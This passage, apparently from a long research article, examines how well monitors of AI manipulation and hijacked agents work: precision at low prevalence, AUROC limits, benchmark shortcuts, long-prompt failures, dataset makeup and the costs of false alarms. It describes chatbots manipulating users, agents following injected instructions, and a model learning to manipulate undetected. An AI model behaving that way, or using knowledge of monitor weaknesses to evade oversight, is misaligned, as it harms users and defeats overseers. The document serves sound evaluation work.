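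*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests monitors that read the early steps of an AI agent's work and predict whether the agent will go on to do something unethical. It reports precision at a stated prevalence alongside F1. Predicting unethical actions is a different task from detecting manipulation, but the metrics behave the same way. Google's Gemma3-27B had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (0.839 against 0.815), but at a prevalence of 8%, only 35% of Gemma's flags would be correct, compared with all of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the unethical cases and Gemma missed 14%.

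The benchmark's 8% comes from estimates of how often users make malicious requests, an acknowledged stand-in for how often models misbehave. If the true prevalence were 0.1%, the same error rates would give Gemma a precision of about 0.6%.

The benchmark's results also show that an F1 score can be uninformative. A monitor that flags everything in a balanced test has 50% precision and 100% sensitivity, for an F1 of 0.667. The tiny model Qwen3-0.6B scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, higher than GPT-4o's average of 0.613.

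### What the area under the ROC curve leaves out

A monitor that produces scores has different error rates at different thresholds. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots its sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen manipulative case a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

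AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, which makes it convenient for comparing results across test sets. But it weights all false-positive rates equally, including rates of 30% or 60% that would be useless in deployment. The part of the curve below a false-positive rate of 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the area. A monitor could catch no manipulation at false-positive rates below 1%, catch all of it from 1% upwards, and still have an AUROC of 0.99. At a prevalence of 0.1%, at most about 9% of that monitor's alarms would be correct at any threshold.

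*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a monitor for high-stakes requests that had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of those requests at a threshold meant to keep the false-positive rate below 5%. The catch rate was low partly because Gao had only 69 benign cases for setting the threshold and had to choose a strict one. The actual false-positive rate was 0.7%.

The same paper gives a clearer example, a monitor that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Gao trained one version to perform well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the chosen threshold it caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) and raised fewer false alarms (6.7% instead of 8.7%). The result was exploratory, and a similar attempt with a 5% limit reduced sensitivity.

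Precision-recall curves show the effect of false alarms more directly than ROC curves because they plot precision against sensitivity, or recall, at each threshold. Suppose one threshold gives a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and a stricter one gives 70% and 0.1%. The two false-positive rates are hard to tell apart on a ROC curve. At a prevalence of 0.1%, however, precision is about 7% at the looser threshold and 41% at the stricter one, and this difference is obvious on a precision-recall curve.

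A precision-recall curve is informative only if it reflects a realistic prevalence of harmful persuasion. A curve drawn directly from a balanced test set shows higher precision than the monitor will have in deployment, where harmful persuasion is rare. Researchers can correct this by calculating precision at each point on the ROC curve, using the prevalence they expect in deployment.

To compare two monitors fairly, researchers should also set their thresholds so that both have the same false-positive rate. Otherwise, one may catch more manipulation only because it flags more of everything. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared monitors of harmful user requests this way, at a false-positive rate that was typically 4.5%. A probe and Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, had almost identical AUROCs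 of 0.809 and 0.811, but at the matched rate the probe caught 31.5% of harmful requests and Llama Guard caught 39.5%. The probe could still catch more than Llama Guard at a rate of 0.09%, so researchers should compare monitors at a rate close to one the operator can tolerate.

### Precision with honest error bars

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, shows how much uncertainty a single precision figure can leave out. The study tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, romance scams, bullying and other harms. ImproveIT Solutions, a software company, commissioned and funded the study. The 2,332 synthetic test cases included many hard negatives, such as legitimate bank warnings and friends joking about a bet.

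On the English cases, about half of which were harmful, precision ranged from 96% to 100% across six categories. Tuzhykov then cautiously estimated precision at lower prevalences, using the lower confidence bound for sensitivity and the upper bound for the false-positive rate. At 1% prevalence, the estimate was 8% to 20%.

For romance scams, the category closest to manipulation, the service raised no false alarms. But the test had fewer than 120 harmless English cases in that category, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3.2%. At a prevalence of 1%, precision could therefore be anywhere from 20% to nearly 100%. It is probably higher than 20%, because that estimate assumes pessimistic values for both error rates, and ordinary traffic contains more easy cases than the test did.

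The gambling results show another weakness of AUROC, which measures how well scores rank cases but not whether the operator has set the cut-off in the right place. The service's risk scores separated harmful from harmless English messages perfectly, giving an AUROC of 1.000, but its rule for recommending action missed 14.4% of the harmful ones.

### Is manipulation fundamentally difficult to detect?

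Srivastav and colleagues argue that manipulation is difficult to detect because it is rare and auditors don't know in advance which kind they are looking for. They add that their test was unusually favourable because the behaviour was obvious, appeared in a single reply and fitted a known category.

For any test, in medicine as much as in AI, the rarity of what it detects determines how low the false-positive rate has to be, but rarity doesn't prove that no monitor can reach that rate. Some of the intrusion detectors Axelsson reviewed in 2000 already came close to his target false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. He wrote that proving detectors could not meet that standard would take as much work as proving they could.

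The second reason depends on how good particular judges are. The evidence that real manipulation would be harder to catch is fairly convincing, since a judge has less to notice when a chatbot applies gentle pressure over many messages than when it openly shames a user about food. Whether false alarms would also be more common is less clear. Most live traffic is nothing like manipulation, and some of it may be easier to recognize as harmless than the benign replies in the test.

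The judges also gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so the researchers had no threshold to raise. We can't tell from the results how many manipulative replies they would catch if an operator allowed false alarms on only 0.1% of benign replies. A monitor that produces scores, or one trained on better examples, might do much better at that rate.

Srivastav and colleagues say that more capable models don't close the gap, partly because GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower F1 than GPT-4.1 when neither had category definitions. But GPT-5.4's false-positive rate was almost half as high, which is arguably an improvement when manipulation is rare. Even so, GPT-5.4's precision at 1% prevalence would be only about 7%.

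Some of the measured false alarms may not have been errors. The researchers labelled each reply by whether their hidden instructions should have triggered the behaviour, and three people then checked a tenth of the data. The majority view matched the label in 95% of cases overall, but in only 87.5% for needless refusals and insecure code. GPT-4.1 also raised the most false alarms in those two categories when it had a description of the category. Without category definitions, a judge could also be marked wrong for correctly noticing a hidden intention other than the labelled one.

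Labelling errors make it hard to prove that any monitor is good enough. If 1% of the replies labelled benign were really manipulative, a perfect monitor would flag them and appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%, more than ten times the 0.09% in the million-conversation example. Confirming a rate as low as 0.09% would take thousands of benign conversations with almost no labelling mistakes, which are hard to get because people often disagree about whether a reply is honest persuasion or manipulation.

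## Do error rates measured on benchmarks hold in deployment?

The precision estimates for rare manipulation in the previous section use a monitor's benchmark sensitivity and false-positive rate and change only the prevalence. This is correct if manipulative conversations are about as easy to detect in deployment as in the benchmark, and benign ones are about as easy to recognize as benign. A company could build such a benchmark from its own traffic by having reviewers label a random sample of conversations, then keeping every manipulative one and a random tenth of the benign ones. Manipulation would be more common in the benchmark than in the traffic, but the conversations in each group would still be typical of that group in deployment.

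Researchers rarely build manipulation benchmarks from live conversations. Most have language models write the manipulative text on request, and some take it from film scripts. A monitor's sensitivity is probably higher on such text than on live conversations, because much of the manipulation is obvious. Its false-positive rate on a benchmark could be higher or lower than in deployment, depending on which benign cases the researchers chose.

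### The spectrum effect

When doctors use a test on a new group of patients, its sensitivity and specificity often change because the group has a different mix of mild cases, severe cases and other conditions that look similar. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains this effect with a simple model. A person has the disease if their true level of something, such as blood glucose, is above a cut-off, and the test measures that level with some error. The test is often wrong for people close to the cut-off and almost always right for people far from it, so its error rates depend on how many people are close to the cut-off.

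In one of their simulations, the average level falls and the disease becomes rarer. Sensitivity falls because most of the remaining patients are only just above the cut-off, and specificity rises because most healthy people are now well below it. They write that the rates would be independent of prevalence only if the test were perfect, or if the disease were simply present or absent and errors were equally likely in the sick and the healthy. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity.

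Manipulation probably comes in degrees too, from a slightly loaded phrase to sustained deceit. In the Claude traffic described earlier, mild potential for reality distortion was about twenty times as common as severe potential. If manipulation follows the same pattern, a monitor tested on severe cases will miss a larger share of cases in deployment than it did on its benchmark.

*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) gives a real example from cervical smear tests. It compares 1,320 women attending routine screening with 461 whom doctors had referred to a clinic after an abnormal smear.

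| Setting | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 5% | 70% | 94% | 12.3 |
| Referral clinic | 62% | 93% | 60% | 2.3 |

Using the clinic's error rates and correcting only for prevalence, we would expect about 12% of positive screening results to be right. The actual figure was about 40%. The estimate was much too low because healthy women at the clinic were far more likely than those in screening to have smears that looked abnormal.

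Some of the difference came from the people reading the slides. When pathologists read them again without knowing the women's history, specificity at the clinic rose from 60% to 77%. A language model that judges conversations might also flag more of them if its prompt identifies their source as a high-risk app.

The two error rates can also change without affecting precision. If sensitivity and the false-positive rate both double, the likelihood ratio stays the same, so precision at a given prevalence does too. Elie and Coste reserve the term "spectrum bias" for changes that alter the likelihood ratio.

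A test's sensitivity can depend on how severe the cases are, even when prevalence hardly differs. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, studied how well pathologists could find a stomach bacterium under the microscope. A genetic test showed that over 90% of patients were infected in both the Portuguese and the Mozambican samples. The same experienced pathologists found the bacterium in 96% of the infected Portuguese patients but only 66% of the infected Mozambicans. Among the infections they found, 5% were mild in Portugal and 21% in Mozambique. The groups also differed in other ways, such as how the laboratories prepared samples for the genetic test, but Lunet and colleagues think milder infections probably explain the lower detection rate in Mozambique.

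### Clear cases and healthy controls

Case-control studies of a diagnostic test compare people who definitely have a disease with people who definitely don't. This leaves out many of the people close to the cut-off, whom the test is most likely to misjudge. Usher-Smith and colleagues ran two simulations in which 20% of people had the disease. Sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99% when the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, but they fell to 85% and 95% when everyone lay on one continuous range.

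They also describe an imaginary doctor choosing a test for bacterial infections. A case-control study, with patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and controls from an orthopaedic clinic, reports 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. At the 10% prevalence in the doctor's own practice, 78% of positive results would then be correct. A study of the general population reports a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, at which only half of the positive results in the practice would be correct.

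A synthetic manipulation benchmark is similar to a case-control study. Instructing a model to "make the user feel guilty" produces a clear case, and instructing it to be helpful produces a healthy control. In deployment, chatbots may apply pressure that nobody asked for and mix it with good advice.

Researchers can also remove borderline cases after the text has been written, by discarding those on which human raters disagree. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides two versions of a dataset of film dialogues, each labelled by three people. One version has all 4,000 dialogues, labelled by majority vote, and the other has only the 2,915 on which all three people agreed. Given a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4 Turbo caught 79% of the manipulative dialogues in the unanimous version and 71% in the full one. Precision was about the same in both, so discarding disputed dialogues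 mainly raised the model's measured sensitivity.

### Which benign cases are in the test?

A monitor's overall false-positive rate is an average of its rates for different kinds of benign case, weighted by how common each kind is. A test with a larger share of hard negatives therefore produces a higher rate.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured how much this matters for a different kind of monitor. An AI agent that uses tools such as email can follow hidden instructions from an attacker instead of the user's. The paper's detectors look for signs of this in records of the agent's actions. One, a simple statistical model, had an AUROC of 0.879 and caught 77% of attacks at its chosen threshold. If 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision would be as follows:

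| Benign sessions in the test | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No hard negatives | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Only hard negatives | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Precision varies by a factor of three across the rows, even though the detector, threshold and attack rate are the same in each. A precision estimate for rare attacks is therefore of little use without a description of the benign cases.

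The gap can be much wider than this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that read only users' messages and look for requests to help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge, wrongly flagged only 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, but 14% of short, harmless questions about security, such as how hackers carried out a well-known data breach, and 20% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

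At those rates, if one prompt in a thousand were an attack and all the benign prompts were ordinary coding prompts, about 23% of flags would be correct. That share would fall to 17% if 1% of the benign prompts were short hard negatives, and to 5% if 10% were. A test whose benign prompts were all hard negatives would put it at 0.6%, which is far too pessimistic for almost any real service.

A manipulation judge's false-positive rate also depends heavily on the kind of benign reply it is judging. Given definitions of all ten categories of hidden intention, GPT-4.1 had an average false-positive rate of 29%, with each category weighted equally. Srivastav and colleagues' detailed results for the same test range from 6% for benign replies in the invented-consensus category to 88% in the political one. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged only 6% of the benign political replies, but 53% of those in the product-promotion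 category, where GPT-4.1 flagged 31%. GPT-5.4 might therefore be the better judge for a news chatbot and GPT-4.1 for a shopping assistant, which a company couldn't learn from the average alone.

### Learning the benchmark instead of the behaviour

A detector can also do well on a benchmark by relying on accidental features of the data. Abbasi and colleagues trained a classifier only on which words and word pairs appear in a session. Its AUROC was 0.999 on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions, but 0.520, barely better than chance, on AgentDojo, which has recordings of real agents facing test attacks.

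The classifier had mostly learned how a language model had generated the AgentDrift data. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign sessions used for training but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. Training the classifier on AgentDojo instead raised its AUROC on that benchmark to 0.996, but AgentDojo also had a shortcut, because nearly all of its successful attacks contained one of five fixed phrases that appeared in none of its benign sessions.

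All the detectors trained on AgentDrift performed about equally badly on AgentDojo. Srivastav and colleagues' classifiers similarly failed when a familiar behaviour appeared in a new context. Detectors trained on manipulation datasets could fail in the same way if one or two models wrote all the manipulative text.

Prompted judges seem to perform better on new data. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt from Meta that asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. Without training on AgentDojo or AgentDrift, it had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. However, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of benign sessions on AgentDojo and 31% on AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift. AgentDrift includes hard negatives, which may explain part of the difference.

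Thresholds didn't transfer reliably either. When the researchers trained the simple statistical detector on four domains, such as banking and email, and tested it on a fifth with unfamiliar tools, it flagged 50–72% of benign sessions. When the training data included the test domain, it flagged 12–32%. A company that copies a threshold from a benchmark could get several times as many false alarms as it planned for, even if the monitor still ranks cases fairly well.

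These drops were measured on only one pair of benchmarks, and hijacked agents leave different evidence from manipulative chatbots, so the drops may not be the same size for manipulation. The shortcuts will probably still appear, since they come from how people build synthetic data.

### Long conversations

Chatbot conversations can be far longer than anything in a typical test set. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones. They made the long attacks by adding a harmful request to a huge amount of harmless code. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

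| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Probe that keeps the highest average over ten tokens | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens | 10% | 0% | 82% |
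| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |

When a probe averages over a long prompt, a short harmful passage has almost no effect on the result. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but a long harmless prompt has many more tokens that could score highly by chance. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also wrongly flagged 82% of the long benign prompts. Both kinds of probe missed similar shares of attacks on short prompts, so a test on short prompts would have given little warning of either failure.

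The problem can largely be fixed. Training on long prompts worked well but made training 22 times as expensive. Averaging over ten tokens at a time and keeping the highest average worked almost as well and needed no long training data.

It's less clear that the same fix would work for manipulation. A single request for help with a cyberattack is harmful wherever it appears, so a probe only has to find it. Manipulation can build up through many mildly loaded messages, none of which would stand out in a window of ten tokens. The closest comparison in the study is a set of synthetic conversations that start out innocent and gradually turn malicious. The ten-token probe missed 26% of those, three times its miss rate for short attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

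### What the manipulation datasets contain

Several well-known datasets measure how often models manipulate people, not how well a monitor detects it. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 660 prompts, written with a language model's help to provoke six kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as flattering the user's opinions or pretending to be human. Three language models judged one reply per prompt from each of 14 models. On average, 48% of replies showed the behaviour their prompt was meant to provoke. The dataset has no separate benign prompts, so it can't give a false-positive rate for ordinary conversations. The judges may also have favoured models from their own families. For example, Gemini rated Gemini models as less biased towards their own brand than the other two judges did.

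Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, used 472 unethical persuasion tasks and 100 neutral ones, written by OpenAI's o1 and checked by people. One language model tried to persuade another over up to 15 turns, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for 15 unethical strategies. Human checkers found its assessments 92.6% accurate. This figure combines misses and false alarms, so it can't be used to estimate precision when manipulation is rare.

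In *CogManip* (2026), 13 models held 13,000 four-turn dialogues with a simulated user. The judges could read the models' written private reasoning as well as their replies, so a monitor that sees only the replies would have less information. The researchers ranked the dialogues by how much manipulation the automated judges had found, then chose 300 for human annotation. The sample covers different intensities of manipulation but isn't random, so it wouldn't show how often the judges are wrong about a typical dialogue.

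Other datasets do test detectors. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) contains conversations in which language models wrote both sides. The models had to use a named manipulation tactic, be persuasive, or simply be helpful. Human annotators found manipulation in 84% of the conversations with a tactic, 75% of the persuasive ones and 10% of the helpful ones. Most of the persuasive conversations were therefore positives and could not serve as hard negatives.

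Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 87% and a sensitivity of 96% for manipulation in general on this dataset. The paper gives no false-positive rate, but between 67% and 76% of the conversations were manipulative, depending on which of its two inconsistent descriptions of the class balance is right. This implies that Gemini wrongly flagged about 29–45% of the benign conversations. At 1% prevalence, a monitor with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would have a precision of 2–3%. Contro and colleagues warn that monitoring a large volume of conversations would probably produce far too many false positives.

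Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, generated 630 conversations to test whether detectors can tell unsolicited product recommendations from those that users asked for. Requested recommendations are good hard negatives because their wording may be almost identical to that of unsolicited ones.

MentalManip consists of film dialogues, and *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses transcripts of reality shows. Because people wrote or spoke this text, it doesn't reflect the habits of any one language model. However, the manipulators are also people, often in dramatic scenes, rather than chatbots giving advice.

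MentalManip also offers a rare comparison between a benchmark and something closer to natural prevalence. To find candidates for the dataset, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo search a whole collection of film dialogue. They checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged 464 (34%) manipulative. On the unanimous version of the finished benchmark, where 69% of dialogues are manipulative, the same model's precision was 79%.

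The drop in precision to 34% is large, but smaller than fixed error rates would predict. On the benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo caught 68% of manipulative dialogues and wrongly flagged 35% of benign ones, so it was only about twice as likely to flag a manipulative dialogue as a benign one. At those rates, 34% of its flags would be correct only if about a fifth of all film dialogue were manipulative, but Wang and colleagues describe manipulation as relatively sparse. More likely, GPT-4 Turbo seldom flagged ordinary film dialogue, and the benchmark's benign cases were unusually hard. A filter had selected all of them for manipulative-sounding language, and GPT-4 Turbo had already flagged most of the candidates once. The comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets.

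The most realistic replies come from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), in which human raters coded how real companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. Across five apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, while a sixth app, Flourish, had none. A companion app's maker has an unusual incentive to manipulate users when they say goodbye, so these rates are weak evidence about the rest of a conversation. The study also excluded replies on which the two raters disagreed.

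| Source | Manipulative cases | Benign cases | Share manipulative | Real chatbot traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Film dialogues | Film dialogues that passed the same filter | About 70% | No |
| Kran and colleagues | Replies to prompts meant to provoke them | Other replies to the same prompts | 48% | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Models given persuasion tasks | No fixed set | Depends on the model | No |
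| Contro and colleagues | Mostly models told to manipulate | Mostly models told to be helpful | 67–76% | No |
| Srivastav and colleagues | Models with hidden instructions | The same models on other topics | About 50% | No |
| *CogManip* | Models talking to a simulated user | No fixed set | Depends on the model | No |
| *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* | Companion apps' replies to a goodbye | Other replies to a goodbye | 37% | Real apps, one kind of moment |

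None of these datasets measures a monitor's errors on a random sample of live conversations. Their conversations are also short. DarkBench has single replies, MentalManip's dialogues average six or seven utterances, and even Liu and colleagues' conversations stop at 15 turns. By contrast, one of the severe cases in Anthropic's traffic lasted more than fifty messages.

Few of the benign cases contain honest persuasion, although it is probably what a manipulation monitor will most often mistake for manipulation. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) includes some. In its test, "aligned" and "misaligned" models argued for different answers, and a judge that didn't know which was which consistently rated the misaligned ones as more manipulative. The test was small, with a single environment, and detection rates varied from run to run. Another possible source is Reddit's ChangeMyView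 forum, where people openly try to change one another's minds. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) uses 3,051 conversations from it, but as examples of persuasion, not as benign cases for a manipulation monitor.

### Tests made deliberately hard

Developers often want a test to be harder than ordinary use, because an easy one leaves no room to measure improvement. OpenAI built both its emotional-reliance test, described earlier, and its mental health test this way. On the mental health test, the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model gave disallowed replies in 73% of cases, and the October version did so in 7%.

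These are error rates for the model's answers, not for a monitor. But a monitor's developers could easily create the same effect by using its past false alarms as a test set. The old monitor would have a false-positive rate close to 100% on that set, whatever its rate in live traffic. A new monitor that raised just as many false alarms overall, but on different conversations, would look much better. Such a set is useful for checking whether particular mistakes have been fixed, but not for estimating precision or choosing between the two monitors.

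### What a benchmark would have to report

If a benchmark reports error rates separately for each kind of case, an operator can estimate precision in deployment by weighting each rate by how common that kind is in its own traffic. Abbasi and colleagues recommend several of the practices below for detectors of hijacked agents, and these practices would also suit manipulation monitors.

- Sensitivity for each kind and severity of manipulation, including cases on which human raters disagreed.
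- The false-positive rate for each kind of benign case, with the number of cases. At a minimum, ordinary traffic should be separate from hard negatives such as honest advocacy and frank warnings.
- What counts as one case, and how the error rates change with the length of the conversation.
- Error rates at several thresholds set on other data, including some strict enough for rare manipulation.
- Results on data from a second source, next to those of a simple word-counting classifier. If the simple classifier does nearly as well, the benchmark probably contains shortcuts.
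- How much the results vary when the same judge runs again.

An invented example shows how an operator could use these figures. A monitor flags 90% of overt manipulation, 40% of subtle manipulation, 10% of hard negatives and 0.1% of ordinary conversations. All the manipulation in the benchmark is overt, and half of the benign cases are hard negatives. In the operator's traffic, 0.1% of conversations are manipulative, 80% of the manipulation is subtle, and only 2% of benign conversations are hard negatives.

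| | Benchmark mix | Operator's mix |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 5.05% | 0.30% |
| Precision at 0.1% prevalence | 1.8% | 14% |

Correcting only for prevalence would make the monitor's flags look much less reliable than they are and hide that it misses half of all manipulation. The operator can find its own mix of benign conversations by reading a random sample of its traffic, since nearly all of it is benign. The mix of overt and subtle manipulation is harder to find, because the monitor flags too few of the subtle cases.

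## What does a false alarm cost, and what does a correct flag gain?

In the last example, 14% of the monitor's flags were correct. Whether that is good enough depends on what the operator does after a flag. If the operator only logs the conversation, six false alarms for every correct flag may do little damage. If the operator blocks the chatbot's reply, six users lose honest advice for each user protected.

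### Break-even precision

Break-even precision is the lowest precision at which acting on flags does more good than harm. Suppose that acting on a correct flag does an average amount of good G, and acting on a false alarm does an average amount of harm H. Acting on flags is worthwhile if precision × G is greater than (1 − precision) × H. The two sides are equal when:

break-even precision = H / (G + H)

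In an invented example, adding a caution to a reply does 20 units of good if the flag is correct and 1 unit of harm if it is false. Blocking the reply does 30 units of good and 10 units of harm in the same cases. Cautions break even at a precision of 1/21, or 4.8%, and blocking breaks even at 10/40, or 25%. At a precision of 14%, adding cautions to 100 flagged replies would do 194 more units of good than harm, while blocking them would do 440 more units of harm than good.

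When GPT-4.1 screened a million conversations in the earlier example, fewer than 1% of its flags were correct. Acting on those flags would be worthwhile only if a correct one did about 114 times as much good as a false alarm did harm. Neither amount has an agreed unit, so operators have to estimate both for each possible response to a flag.

### What each response does

Logging a conversation does the least harm, but the operator keeps a private conversation that it might otherwise have deleted. A data leak could expose the user and anyone the conversation describes, such as an ex-partner who never used the chatbot. A correct log entry helps later users only if someone acts on it, for example by noticing that false deadlines have doubled since the last model update and fixing the cause.

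If a member of staff reads the conversation, the user loses more privacy, whether or not the flag is correct. At two minutes each, reviewing GPT-4.1's 100,780 flags would also take about 3,400 hours, or nearly four hours for each manipulative conversation found. Review lets staff dismiss false alarms before anyone acts on them. But by the time a reviewer confirms the false deadline in the savings app, the customer may already have moved her £5,000.

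A caution such as "Check this deadline with the fund before you decide" could reach her in time and would leave the choice to her. If the deadline is real, the caution wastes a little of her time and makes an honest fund look suspicious. Other mistakes could do more harm. Someone who sees a caution under a true warning about untreated diabetes might put off seeing a doctor. If most cautions are wrong, users may also learn to ignore the correct ones.

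Blocking or rewriting a flagged reply is the only way to keep manipulation from reaching the user at all, but it also suppresses honest advice most directly when the flag is wrong. Suppose a woman asks whether her partner's behaviour is dangerous, and the chatbot bluntly tells her that it is. A monitor could mistake this for an appeal to fear. If the system replaces the answer with something vaguer, she and her children may suffer, and she will probably never know that she missed a warning. Waiting for the monitor to check each reply can also slow the chatbot for everyone.

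Acting against an account makes sense only if its holder caused the manipulation. Suspending the savings app's customer would punish the person the monitor should protect. But if the company behind the app told the chatbot to invent deadlines, cutting off the company could protect all its customers. Acting on a false alarm could deprive them of a legitimate service and ruin an honest business, so the operator would need much stronger evidence than a single flag.

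Using flags in training affects the most people. Correct flags can make the model less manipulative in every later conversation, while false alarms can teach it to be evasive with everyone. The model might also learn to manipulate in ways the monitor doesn't detect. The flag rate would then fall even if manipulation was as common as before.

### Break-even precision for monitors of reasoning errors

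*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) estimated break-even precision for monitors that look for mistakes in a model's mathematical reasoning. Four small open-weight models solved problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Their average stated confidence was at least 95% when they made their first mistake, so they would need an outside monitor to catch it.

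Theron imitated a monitor's flag by setting the model's stated confidence to 10% and letting the model continue. He did this at the first wrong step and at correct steps, and compared the results with those from setting it to 95%. For the results below, the prompt also told the model to recheck its work if its confidence was below 50%. Gains and losses are in percentage points of correct final answers.

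| Model | Gain from a correct flag | Loss from a false alarm | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |

A monitor with 40% precision would therefore improve Qwen's answers and make Llama's worse. After a false alarm, Llama reconsidered its work 92% of the time and often abandoned a correct solution.

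Theron calculated these figures without running a monitor. His correct flags always marked the first wrong step, which a real monitor would often miss, so break-even precision is probably higher in practice. The loss for Phi-4 was not statistically significant.

The gains and losses from flagging manipulation are harder to quantify because they can't be counted in correct answers. But an operator that asks its model to revise flagged replies could run a similar test by also asking it to revise honest replies. If the model drops a true warning whenever someone questions that warning, the operator would need a very precise monitor.

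### False alarms in breast screening

Breast screening provides some of the best-documented evidence of how false alarms affect people. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) analysed nearly three million mammograms from 903,495 American women in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*. About 9% of standard digital mammograms led to a false-positive recall, in which doctors called for further tests but diagnosed no cancer within a year or before the next screening. Over ten years, the estimated chance of at least one false-positive recall was 56% with annual screening and 38% with screening every two years.

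*Quality of life following a false positive mammogram* (Gram, Lund and Slenker, 1990) reports interviews with 126 women who had a false-positive result and 152 who had a negative one. Eighteen months after screening, 29% of the women with a false positive were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of those with a negative result. Seven women called the false alarm the worst thing they had ever experienced, but most looked back on it as one of many minor stresses, and 98% said they would attend another screening.

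Studies differ on how long the distress lasts. According to *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*, this may be because they measure different things. European studies that asked specifically about the consequences of breast screening found long-term effects, while an American study that used a general anxiety questionnaire found only a temporary increase in anxiety. The review also cites British evidence that distress can last up to three years and seems to depend on how invasive the follow-up tests are. *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography* (Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen, 2015) followed 272 Danish women for three years and found that their distress decreased after doctors ruled out cancer.

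False alarms may also discourage women from returning for screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites American data in which 77% of women returned after a correct negative result, but only 61% after a false positive that required another check within months. Other data in the review show a drop of only about 3%. The women who stayed away after a false positive had about three times the odds of a cancer appearing between screenings.

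Women know when a clinic calls them back, but chatbot users usually don't know when a monitor flags their conversation. The evidence on distress is therefore more relevant to cautions and account suspensions than to logging. Blocking an answer could seriously harm a user without distressing her, if she never learns what the chatbot would have told her.

### When correct findings don't help

Screening can be worthwhile even if most positive results are false. *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral* reports that 71% of the women referred after a mammogram in the Netherlands in 2019 had a false positive, but it still describes organised screening as pivotal in reducing deaths from breast cancer. A programme can also find many real cancers without saving lives.

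The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) randomly assigned 202,638 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 74 to three groups. Half had no screening, a quarter had an annual ultrasound scan, and a quarter had an annual blood test, followed by an ultrasound scan if the result was suspicious. Screening ended in 2011. *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) reports the results up to June 2020, a median of 16.3 years after the women joined.

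| Group | Women analysed | Diagnosed with ovarian or tubal cancer | Died of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test first | 50,625 | 522 (1.03%) | 296 (0.58%) |
| Ultrasound | 50,623 | 517 (1.02%) | 291 (0.57%) |
| No screening | 101,314 | 1,016 (1.00%) | 619 (0.61%) |

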